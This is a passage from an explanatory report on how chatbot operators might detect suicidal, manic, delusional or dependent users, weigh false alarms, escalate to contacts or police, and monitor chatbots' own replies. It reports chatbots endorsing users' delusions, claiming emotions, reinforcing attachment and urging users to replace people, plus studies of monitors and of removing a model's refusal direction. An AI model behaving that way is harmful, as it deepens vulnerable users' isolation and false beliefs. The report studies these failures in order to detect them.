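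OpenAI's mental health guidelines also cover milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. But the 0.07% figure refers to emergencies, so it may leave out someone who calmly believes that a chatbot is a trapped goddess and still goes to work. The attachment guidelines depend on whether the attachment harms the rest of the user's life, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it judges this when the user never mentions such harm.

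If a monitor had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% for psychosis and mania, it would correctly flag 630 people in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only 6% of its flags would be correct, half the share it would get right for suicidal planning at the same accuracy. Real accuracy is probably lower, given how much people disagree about which messages are delusional. All 19 participants expressed a bond with the chatbot. If a monitor flagged a sign like this that appeared in every true case and in just 5% of other users, only 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

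OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 93% in difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% in conversations about emotional reliance. These tests measured ChatGPT's replies in conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show how many users with these signs a monitor would find.

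### Classifiers for emotional use

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built classifiers for emotional aspects of chatbot use and compared the results with what users said about themselves (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

The 25 classifiers, each an LLM given a written question, ran in two stages. Five first checked the whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of them found its theme, the LLM then answered narrower questions linked to that theme. Twelve of the narrower questions were about the user's messages, such as whether the user was seeking support. Six were about the chatbot's messages, such as whether it used a pet name, and two were about a message together with its reply.

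In the original design, a conversation counted as triggering a narrow classifier if any of its messages did. Phang and colleagues note that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. They checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples and describe the results as statistics about groups, not precise judgements of individual conversations.

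They then ran the classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never. A small number triggered a single classifier in more than half of their conversations. A service-wide average would hide these people, who are the ones a dependence monitor needs to find.

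About 400 users had also answered a survey. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect how people relate to the chatbot. But people can consider a chatbot a friend without depending on it, and those who answer a pop-up survey may differ from those who close it.

A four-week trial with 981 people gave the classifiers a harder test by comparing their results with standard questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start or had less contact with other people had more emotional cues in their conversations. There was no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use. So the classifiers tracked loneliness better than dependence, even though two of the five broad ones were meant to detect dependence and problematic use.

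This may be partly because few participants were dependent. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little variation to detect. The researchers also assigned topics to many participants, and someone told to discuss a treasured memory will sound emotional whether or not they depend on the chatbot.

Dependence may also develop without emotional talk. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues found that longer daily use was more strongly linked to dependence among people assigned practical topics, such as saving money, than among those who chose their own. Someone who can't write an email or decide what to eat without asking a chatbot may never say anything affectionate to it, so a monitor that looks for affection would miss them.

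### Time spent with the chatbot

The trial also tested whether usage time is a useful signal. Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for starting levels, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent at the end of the four weeks, and reported more problematic use. But the links were weak: Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between total time and the change in how much people socialised, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation.

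People's own answers at the start predicted much more. Each extra point of initial loneliness went with 0.88 more points at the end, and each extra point of initial dependence with 0.76 more. A service would therefore probably learn more about a user's loneliness from one short questionnaire than from a month of usage records.

The trial also does not show that time with a chatbot made people worse off. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

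The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. By contrast, the longest of the 19 chat histories contained 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides. The trial can't show what happens at that level of use, where a stronger link is quite possible.

### Night-time use and long sessions

Timestamps could help detect mania, since a manic person may sleep little and write a lot, and a monitor can detect both without interpreting the messages. This might have worked in some cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a woman who, after 36 hours without sleep, spent another night awake asking ChatGPT to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with total insomnia and grandiose delusions. Her parents had taken her phone and found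 thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. She also had a fever and cold symptoms, so her doctors had to consider causes other than the chatbot.

Most reports of harm associated with chatbot use don't mention intensive use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, about half from users themselves and the rest from other people. Just over half of the reports described delusions, and 8.6% described mania. Intensive use, defined as most waking hours or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight, appeared in 22.7% of reports, and loss of sleep in 15.7%. The true figures could be higher, since people don't report everything.

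The reports differed greatly depending on who wrote them. Other people mentioned intensive use about twice as often as users did (31% against 15%), while users mentioned compulsive use far more often (21% against 4%). Families can see that someone is on their phone all night, but only the user may know that they tried to stop and couldn't. Much like a family, a monitor can track hours of use but may not detect the loss of control that the definition of compulsive use also requires.

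A monitor that flagged night-time use alone would flag too many people, partly because some people turn to mental-health chatbots when nobody else is awake. Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that 66.9% of 102,684 users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, had used it at least once between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (2026), students averaged 17.5 interactions between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m. and 4.6 during the rest of the day.

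The best data on timing concern depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat histories of 766 people with their scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. By the usual conversion, night-time use alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of about 0.60. Sehgal and colleagues point out that insomnia, loneliness, shift work and caring for someone could all explain the difference.

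The words people used were no more informative. The best language-only model had an AUC of 0.59 and found 49% of the people with symptoms. About 34% of the people it flagged had symptoms, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that this was too weak to justify silently screening private histories. They didn't test whether combining language and timing would work better.

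Long sessions are rarer than night-time use, so they are a better signal, but still too weak to act on alone. If 22.7% of people with psychosis or mania had the marathon sessions described in the 185 reports, and only one in 1,000 other users did, about 14% of flags would be correct at OpenAI's estimated base rate. The monitor would also miss more than three-quarters of the cases. Some people come to harm after few messages. The shortest of the 19 logs had only 125 messages, though it may not have been that person's full history.

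Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* notes that chatbot use may worsen an illness in someone already prone to it, and that the woman looking for her brother had other risk factors, including lack of sleep and a prescribed stimulant. A monitor can detect mania from long nights of messages whether they are a cause or a symptom, but shortening the sessions will treat the illness only if they are a cause.

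### Typing speed and changes from a person's own norm

Typing speed does not consistently indicate a racing or slowed mind. *Tapping into truth* (2025) cites one study in which people with more depressive symptoms typed more slowly and another in which they typed faster, though the second result was weak and was not significant after statistical correction. In a third study, people typed more slowly when their own symptoms were worse, but there was no link between symptoms and speed across different people. Slow typing may therefore reflect a person's usual speed rather than their symptoms.

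*Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (2026), a review of such signals, found similarly mixed results for single measures. Three studies that combined several typing measures reported AUCs of 0.89 to 0.98, far above the 0.60 for night-time use. Those results would need to hold up in new groups of people before a service relied on them. A service would also need to record keystrokes, since a finished message doesn't show how fast someone typed it. Many users would find this recording more intrusive than having software read what they chose to send.

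Few of these studies concern mania, and those that do are less encouraging. *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata* (2025) found that 18 people with bipolar disorder, an illness with manic and usually depressive episodes, typed more irregularly than 12 healthy people. This is a difference between people with and without a diagnosis, but a monitor would need to tell a manic week from a normal one in the same person.

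Phone data have been only a little better at detecting mania. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026) describes a year-long study in which several measures of phone use changed in the one or two weeks before a depressive episode. Only two changed before a manic episode, both counts of unanswered calls. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* (2026) examines how strongly one day's behaviour carried over into the next. During manic episodes, this carry-over increased consistently only in the sleep measures. A chatbot company knows when someone is using its app, but that is a much poorer guide to sleep than a phone's record of when it was left untouched.

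Comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones should help a monitor detect mania, because mania is a change from the person's norm. *From self-narration to a worldview* (2026) compared texts that one patient with bipolar disorder wrote at different times. When manic, the patient used about ten times as many names of people, places and things, although the variety of vocabulary hardly changed. A monitor without the earlier texts would have had no reason to flag the number of names. But this is one patient, and a user who starts researching a family tree will also mention many more names than before.

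Comparing users with their own past behavior also produces false alarms, because everyone has unusual days. A monitor that flagged the busiest 1% of each daily user's days would flag each user three or four times a year, usually for something like a thesis deadline or a new baby. Requiring several changes at once, such as more messages, less apparent sleep and a new conviction of having a special mission, would exclude most of these false alarms. It would also require weeks of history from before the changes began, which a service doesn't have for a new user or for someone who was already ill when they first opened the app.

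## Which signals justify which response

The more harm a response would do if the alarm were false, the stronger the signal needs to be. Sending 200 messages in one night is weak evidence of mania, but it is enough for a chatbot to suggest sleep. It would never justify a police visit.

| Response | Who learns of the flag | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | Nobody else | An oddly careful answer |
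| Helpline banner | Nobody else | Slight irritation |
| Direct question about suicide | Nobody else | An awkward moment |
| Human review | The operator's staff | Strangers read a private conversation |
| Notice to a chosen contact or parent | Someone the user knows | A relative or friend learns something private, which may be untrue |
| Emergency services or police | People who may be able to use force | Fear, and possibly an involuntary evaluation |

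### How likely a true case has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is a true case, *B* the benefit of responding to a true case, and *C* the harm of responding to a false one. On average, responding does *p* × *B* of good and (1 − *p*) × *C* of harm. The good is greater when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If the benefit is twenty times the harm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The clinicians and managers at Cerebral reached the same figure when they agreed to review twenty needless flags to avoid missing one crisis. If the benefit only equals the harm, the threshold is 50%. At ChatGPT's base rate, about 12% of the flags from a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right. That monitor is accurate enough for a response with the 4.8% threshold, but not for one with the 50% threshold.

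*B* depends on whether the response helps as well as on how bad the danger is. Suppose a needless banner does one unit of harm, and getting a suicidal person to talk to a counsellor does 400 units of good. If one in 20 suicidal people who see the banner contacts a counsellor, *B* is 20 and the threshold is 4.8%. If only one in 400 does, *B* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, even though the danger is the same. A response that makes things worse even for people at risk isn't justified at any probability.

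The formula compares responding with doing nothing, but an operator usually has a milder response available. Suppose the banner has a benefit of 20 and a harm of 1, and a police visit has a benefit of 60 and a harm of 40. The visit is better than doing nothing when the probability of risk is above 40%. But it adds 40 units of benefit and 39 of harm over the banner, so the threshold for choosing it instead of the banner is 39/79, or about 49%.

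The definition of a true case also depends on the response. For a banner, it is anyone who would welcome help, while for a police visit it is someone who will probably come to serious harm within hours unless an officer arrives.

### Changing the chatbot's reply

The mildest response is to tell the chatbot about the flag and let it answer differently. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* by giving eight language models about 3,200 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Each model answered each post in four conditions: with the post alone, with a label describing the post's content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the label and the protocol. An LLM judge checked every reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

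The label made the models engage more often, but their replies were no safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the share of replies with at least one fault rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected 12.9% of the posts without the label and 1.2% with it, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On posts from X, the label made Gemma-3-27B less likely to ignore distress, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of the inaccurate replies recommended irrelevant sources of help or an inappropriate degree of escalation.

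The protocol worked much better. It significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons by itself and in all 24 with the label. With both, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The label added little, so most of the improvement came from telling the model how to respond.

Goel and colleagues also examined why some models refuse to talk to suicidal people. They defined a "refusal direction" as the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. None of these requests mentioned suicide, yet a post's position along this direction predicted whether the two models that refused most would refuse to answer it. When the researchers removed the direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activity, refusals almost disappeared, but faulty replies to the Reddit posts rose from 48% to 72%.

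These results concern single posts, and no suicidal person judged the replies. Much of the same team had also developed the list of faults, so the protocol and the scoring may reflect the same idea of a good answer. The experiment assigned one of the protocol's three levels of concern to each collection of posts, not to each person, so it doesn't show whether a monitor can choose the right level for an individual. It does show that an operator shouldn't expect a chatbot to do better just because the word "suicidal" is attached to a conversation.

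### Helplines and direct questions

A helpline banner is easy to justify because a needless one does little harm, but its benefit is harder to establish. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people contact a helpline after seeing its number, or whether those people feel better afterwards. The number who do contact one could be low, since the banner reaches people who chose to write to a chatbot when they could have called someone.

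Repeating the helpline banner probably helps less each time. Someone who has ignored it thirty times is unlikely to call the next time they see it, so a continuing crisis, like Adam Raine's, needs a different response.

Asking a direct question about suicide is only slightly more burdensome than showing a banner, and it gives the operator new evidence. Research has not supported the common worry that asking could put the idea in someone's head. Suppose 12% of flags are correct, half of the people truly at risk answer yes, and 5% of the others do too. After a yes, the probability of a true case rises to about 58%. After a no, it is still about 7%, because many people at risk deny it. A no is therefore a reason not to escalate, but the operator should keep the helpline number on the screen.

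Asking also respects the person more than the later steps do, because nobody else has to read the conversation to find out what it meant. It would be the natural response to the woman who asked about her cat, her savings and a letter for her niece, since she could explain if she is moving to Portugal.

### What each signal supports

The Columbia scale gives a rough order for the signals. Its short version starts with wishing to be dead, followed by thoughts of suicide, thoughts about a method, some intention to act, and a worked-out plan with intent. The last question covers attempts and preparations, such as giving away belongings or writing a farewell note. Services commonly treat intent, a plan with intent, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months as urgent.

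| Signal | Evidence that it matters | Strongest response it supports alone |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Odds of later suicide about three times as high, but very few people die | Banner and direct question |
| Plan | Odds ratio of 8.5, from only four studies | Human review |
| Access to means | More typical of Crisis Text Line conversations that ended with emergency services | Direct question, and help putting the means out of reach |
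| Stated time | Little direct evidence, but it shows how long there is to help | Immediate human review |
| Recent attempt | Triggers a full evaluation at the Veterans Health Administration | Human review |
| Request for method details | Little evidence about outcomes, and many innocent reasons | Refusing the details and asking why |
| Farewell message | Counts as preparation on the Columbia scale | Direct question, then human review unless it is clearly fiction |

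The last column is a judgement, because no study has tested which response to a chatbot message leads to the best outcome. The evidence in the middle column is also weaker than it looks. The odds ratios describe deaths over years, but an operator deciding whether to call a user's relative needs to know the risk that night. The results from crisis services show only what led trained workers to call for help.

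A combination of signals can justify a stronger response than a single signal. "I think about dying", "I've decided how" and "it will be on Friday" together describe a person with a plan, some intent and a deadline. That clearly justifies human review and a notice to someone the person has chosen. A monitor still shouldn't count related signals as independent evidence, since a novelist's farewell scene may contain a plan, a method and a time.

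When a user asks for details of a suicide method, the chatbot should refuse to give them whatever the reason for asking, because the harm of giving them to a suicidal person is so great and a novelist can manage without them. It should still continue the conversation. Goel and colleagues also distinguish refusing dangerous help from refusing to engage with the person.

The case for calling emergency services is clearest when someone writes that they have already hurt themselves badly. The harm has happened, so no prediction is needed, and an ambulance could save them if it arrives quickly. The case is almost as strong when someone says they intend to hurt themselves within the hour. It weakens quickly for less urgent signals, because the person may change their mind, and a milder response may help them do so.

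An operator that waits for a plan, a means and a time will also miss people who act on impulse.

### Telling a parent or a chosen contact

Trusted Contact, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult ChatGPT user name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert. The contact has to accept the invitation within a week. If software then detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact directly. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a link to advice, but no part of the conversation.

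The current rules, in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the trigger as talk of suicide, whereas the May announcement used the broader term self-harm. OpenAI also promises that nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact unless the user has received a warning. The sample message tells the contact that they are "not responsible for keeping them safe".

The design lowers *C* in several ways. The user chose the contact, knows an alert may be coming, and can explain a misunderstanding before a frightened friend calls. Human review removes some false alarms. The warning itself may also help if it prompts the user to call the friend first.

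It also has drawbacks. A user who doesn't want the alert can remove the contact at any time, presumably including after the warning. An hour is quick for a human review, but a crisis can develop in minutes, and the contact may be asleep. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. The people who need it most may be the least likely to use it, since someone badly isolated may have nobody to name. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people have signed up, how many alerts it has sent or how many were right.

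Teenagers get less choice about alerts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Trained reviewers check each case, and parents can't read the conversations. Either can end the link, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. The description doesn't mention warning the teenager before an alert goes out.

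OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false and argues that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That is right if most parents respond kindly. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and for them *B* may be negative even when the alert is correct. For example, a self-harm alert outed the student in Durham to an unsupportive family. A teenager who fears this can refuse to link accounts, but then a parent who might have helped will not be alerted.

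Anthropic's published protocol for Claude.ai, which is open only to adults, stops earlier. It describes supportive replies and a helpline banner, but no notice to relatives or police. The company has separate internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a risk is when a concern reaches it in other ways, such as a report from another user. An adult who tells Claude about a plan therefore keeps control over who finds out, but if they ignore the banner, the protocol describes no further step to involve anyone else.

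### When to call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

The first part of that policy drew intense scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police alleged the 18-year-old attacker killed eight people, wounded some 25 others and then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her account the previous June. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police.

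*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. It also quotes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so the change was not purely a reaction to the shooting.

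The banned perpetrator had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. Banning someone stops the chatbot from helping them, but it can also remove them from monitoring while they are still dangerous.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, it still describes crisis resources, advice to seek emergency help and notices to parents. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison. Without those figures or data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser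 criteria led to more referrals or better ones. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for a lower threshold when other people's lives are at stake. If a correct referral does 100 times as much good as a false one does harm, a probability of about 1% is enough to justify a referral. But one case doesn't show how many other accounts looked the same in June 2025. If there were thousands, reviewers would have had no way to pick out this one, and a lower threshold would have sent the police thousands of reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

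Self-harm is different because the operator would be overriding the privacy of the same person it wants to protect. OpenAI has considered an exception for children, and said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and no parent could be reached. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called alerting the authorities in such cases "very reasonable", according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*.

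In the same interview, Altman feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by it. This was a rough guess, but it gives a sense of the odds. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% would mean 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if all 1,500 were among them, only one in 800 of those flagged would die. A police visit to each would be justified only if a correct visit did at least 799 times as much good as a needless one did harm. Although some people would say that a life is worth far more than that, 1.2 million visits a week would overwhelm the police, and each needless visit would then also delay help for someone else. *C* therefore grows with the number of flags, so sending police to everyone flagged could be sensible for ten people but disastrous for a million.

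There is little evidence on what such visits achieve. In the records from American schools, some students reached urgent care because of an alert, and officers frightened others for no reason. Facebook has the longest experience with adults. Since 2017 it has used software to look for posts and videos that suggest a risk of suicide, and its reviewers can ask local emergency services to check on the person. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that this work had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. The company doesn't appear to have published how many of them were in danger, how many the visit harmed, or how they were doing a year later. Without that information, a count of visits isn't enough to tell whether *B* is large, small or negative.

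### What the law requires

American states have mostly required the milder responses. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must publish details of the protocol, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

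From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have shown. This will be the first such count for many services, but it doesn't measure how many people got help. An operator could double its count by showing referrals to more people who don't need them, such as novelists writing about a character in crisis.

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require operators to detect suicidal talk and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a way to escalate when the signs are severe or keep returning. Oregon's law is the most specific. It requires operators to draw on clinical best practice in deciding what else to do for someone who still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.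 This addresses the problem of giving someone the same helpline number over and over, although operators must still decide what to do instead. Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii's as the only other law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but California's law contains the same requirement.

A second California law, SB 1119, goes further by limiting how long minors can talk to chatbots and requiring operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it.

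The share of alerts to parents that are wrong depends on what counts as detecting a threat. If every flag from a monitor counted, and 12% of flags were correct, about seven in eight alerts would be wrong. Far fewer would be wrong if a threat counted only after a trained person had read the conversation.

New York's new law on chatbots for minors will ban twelve kinds of unsafe feature from January 2027, including designs that encourage self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law regulates what the chatbot does, which is easier to check than what the child is feeling.

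Whether a company must warn the police is an open legal question. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge account (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has applied the duty at the centre of the suit to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Liability also changes a company's incentives. A company can be sued over a missed case, while a false alarm mostly harms the user. Suppose a fair weighing treats a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives an alert threshold of 4.8%. A company that fears lawsuits might act as if a missed case were 200 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. Laws that penalize missed cases but not false alarms will therefore lead to too many alerts, unless they also require companies to count false alarms.

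### The duty to rescue and the right to privacy

The argument for alerting someone without the user's consent has four premises: the company knows the user is in danger, it can easily get help, the help would work, and anyone in that position ought to act.

The first is usually false when a conversation is flagged, because the company knows only that a score has crossed a threshold, and most people with that score may be safe. It becomes more plausible after a direct question and a careful human review. It was most plausible in Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the messages and some were worried enough to want the police involved.

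The second premise leaves out the burden on the user. Emailing the police is almost no burden to the company, but it may bring officers to the user's door. The third premise is the weakest, because hardly anyone has measured whether alerts and visits help. It is most plausible when an ambulance is sent to someone who is already injured, and least plausible when police visit someone who is sad and afraid of them.

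Few people would reject the fourth premise entirely. The disagreement is about whether a chatbot company is more like a passer-by who happens to see someone in trouble or a therapist who has invited them to confide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* says that a human therapist would have had to report one suicidal ChatGPT user as a danger to herself. Altman has called for conversations with AI to have the same privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, Futurism reported. The comparison doesn't fully support him, because a therapist's confidentiality has exceptions for serious danger. Nor does it fully support his critics, since a therapist has met the patient, can ask more questions, and isn't working from a flag that is usually wrong.

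The case for privacy assumes that people write to chatbots in confidence. Many clearly do, and Futurism described angry reactions when users learned that OpenAI might report some conversations to the police. A company can weaken this assumption by explaining its rules in advance, but only if people read them.

Its next premise is that adults may decide who learns about their suicidal thoughts. This is persuasive for someone who has lived with such thoughts for years and manages them, but less so in a crisis that may pass by morning, since many people who survive one are glad that somebody interfered. The premise doesn't apply to threats against others and applies only partly to children. Trusted Contact largely avoids the conflict by asking for consent when the user is calmer, which is a good reason to prefer it to any alert the user hasn't agreed to.

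The last premise is that alerts will make people stop disclosing. Every alert, right or wrong, then does extra harm *D* to people who read about it and decide to keep quiet. The threshold becomes (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *B*). If *B* is twenty times *C*, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.5% when *D* equals *C*, and to 29% when *D* is five times *C*. Flags that are right 12% of the time would justify an alert only in the first case.

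Nobody knows how large *D* is for chatbots. Some students said they hid their feelings from school software, which suggests only that *D* isn't zero. It is probably small for banners and questions, moderate for alerts to contacts whom users choose, and large for police visits that make the news. An operator could measure part of it by checking whether people write less openly after receiving an alert or a warning. Until someone does, calling the police over self-harm is hard to justify unless a human reviewer has read enough of the conversation to be confident that the person has already acted or is about to.

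## Monitoring what the AI does

Most of the monitors described so far infer something about a person from what they type. An operator could monitor the chatbot's replies instead. If a chatbot writes to a lonely man that it understands him better than his sister ever will, software can flag the sentence without working out how lonely he is, and the company can retrain the chatbot to stop writing such things.

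*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, which a team at Microsoft published in November 2026, argues for monitoring the AI's replies. Psychological harm may take many conversations to develop, and it depends on circumstances that an operator can't see. An affectionate reply might amuse one user and deepen another's isolation. But the operator has a record of the replies, and they are the part of the conversation it controls. Monitoring them also means that fewer people have to read and label what users have confided.

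However, a person can be in danger while the chatbot's replies look fine. The woman who asked about her cat, her savings and a letter to her niece would probably get the names of some animal shelters, an explanation of bank transfers and a touching letter. Those replies would contain nothing for a monitor to flag, so an operator that wants to find people like her still has to monitor what users write.

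### Microsoft's detectors

The Microsoft team chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and that a rater can recognise from a single reply. The examples here are invented.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | "I don't want to stop existing." |
| Claiming human experience | "My brother went through the same thing." |
| Claiming a physical body | "I'm curled up beside you on the sofa." |
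| Claiming emotions | "I missed you today." |
| Reinforcing attachment | "Stay a bit longer. I get lonely when you leave." |
| Encouraging the user to replace people | "You don't need them. You have me." |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "Whatever you decide, I'll say you were right." |
| Encouraging privacy violations | "Here's how to read her messages without her noticing." |

The definitions include exceptions. A chatbot can summarise what philosophers think about machine consciousness without claiming to be conscious itself.

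Hardly any labelled examples of these behaviours existed, so the team generated its own. Software wrote prompts and short scenarios designed to provoke each behaviour, several chatbots answered them, and an LLM judge checked each reply three times for each behaviour. This produced 47,062 replies with about 374,000 labels. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, because each prompt targeted one of the eight behaviours and often failed to provoke it. One person labelled 644 of the replies and agreed with the LLM on 92.4% of the labels.

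The best monitor was a cascade of a logistic regression and an LLM judge. On replies that the person had labelled, its precision was 0.86 and its recall was 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours. The LLM judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, so the cascade's main benefit was that it needed 73% fewer calls to the LLM. All the monitors did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.58. Claims to have a feeling, such as "that makes me sad", are hard to distinguish from ordinary politeness, such as "I'm sorry to hear that".

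The team then ran the monitors on real conversations. In 177 replies from the chat logs of people with delusional spirals, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct. In excerpts from Replika, a companion app, the figure was about 76%, based on a sample of only 100 flags. Role-play seems to have caused many of the errors. The LLM judge alone flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained stage directions, such as the chatbot taking the user's hand. The team had left role-play out of its synthetic data, so the first-stage classifier had little chance to learn how to handle it.

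It isn't clear whether these flags are mistakes, and the paper doesn't settle it. Most Replika users presumably know that an app has no hands, but one person in the delusional logs came to believe that a fictional character was real.

The largest test used 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with older OpenAI models. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of them and the LLM judge alone flagged 0.4%. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because the cascade flags a reply only if the judge does too. Nobody checked how many of the flags were correct.

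#### Flags that recur

In 705 conversations from the delusional logs, when the cascade flagged a behaviour in one reply, the chatbot was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to repeat it in the next. The increase was smallest for claims of emotion and largest for reinforcing attachment. A chatbot that reinforced attachment in 5% of its replies overall would do so in about 37% of the replies that came straight after one flagged for it.

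This recurrence doesn't prove that the chatbots got worse as the conversations went on. Suppose a chatbot reinforces attachment in half of its replies in one conversation out of ten, and never in the other nine. Its overall rate is 5%, but its rate after a flag is 50%, ten times as high, even though its behavior hasn't escalated. The recurrence does make it reasonable to count flags over a conversation, since a conversation with several is very different from one with a single stray remark.

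The Microsoft team warns that flags are not evidence of harm to any individual user, and that nobody should use them to judge particular users or conversations. The team had no information about what happened to the users. Researchers would have to follow users over time to learn which patterns of flags, if any, come before harm.

### What tests of replies have found

*DelusionEval* tests newer models on the delusional chat logs. It gives a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asks for the next reply. An LLM judge then checks the reply for 16 behaviours. Each test uses the original transcript, so the model's new replies never become part of the conversation.

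The table shows the share of replies with two of these behaviours.

| Model | Discouraged self-harm | Endorsed a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 28.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 36.7% |
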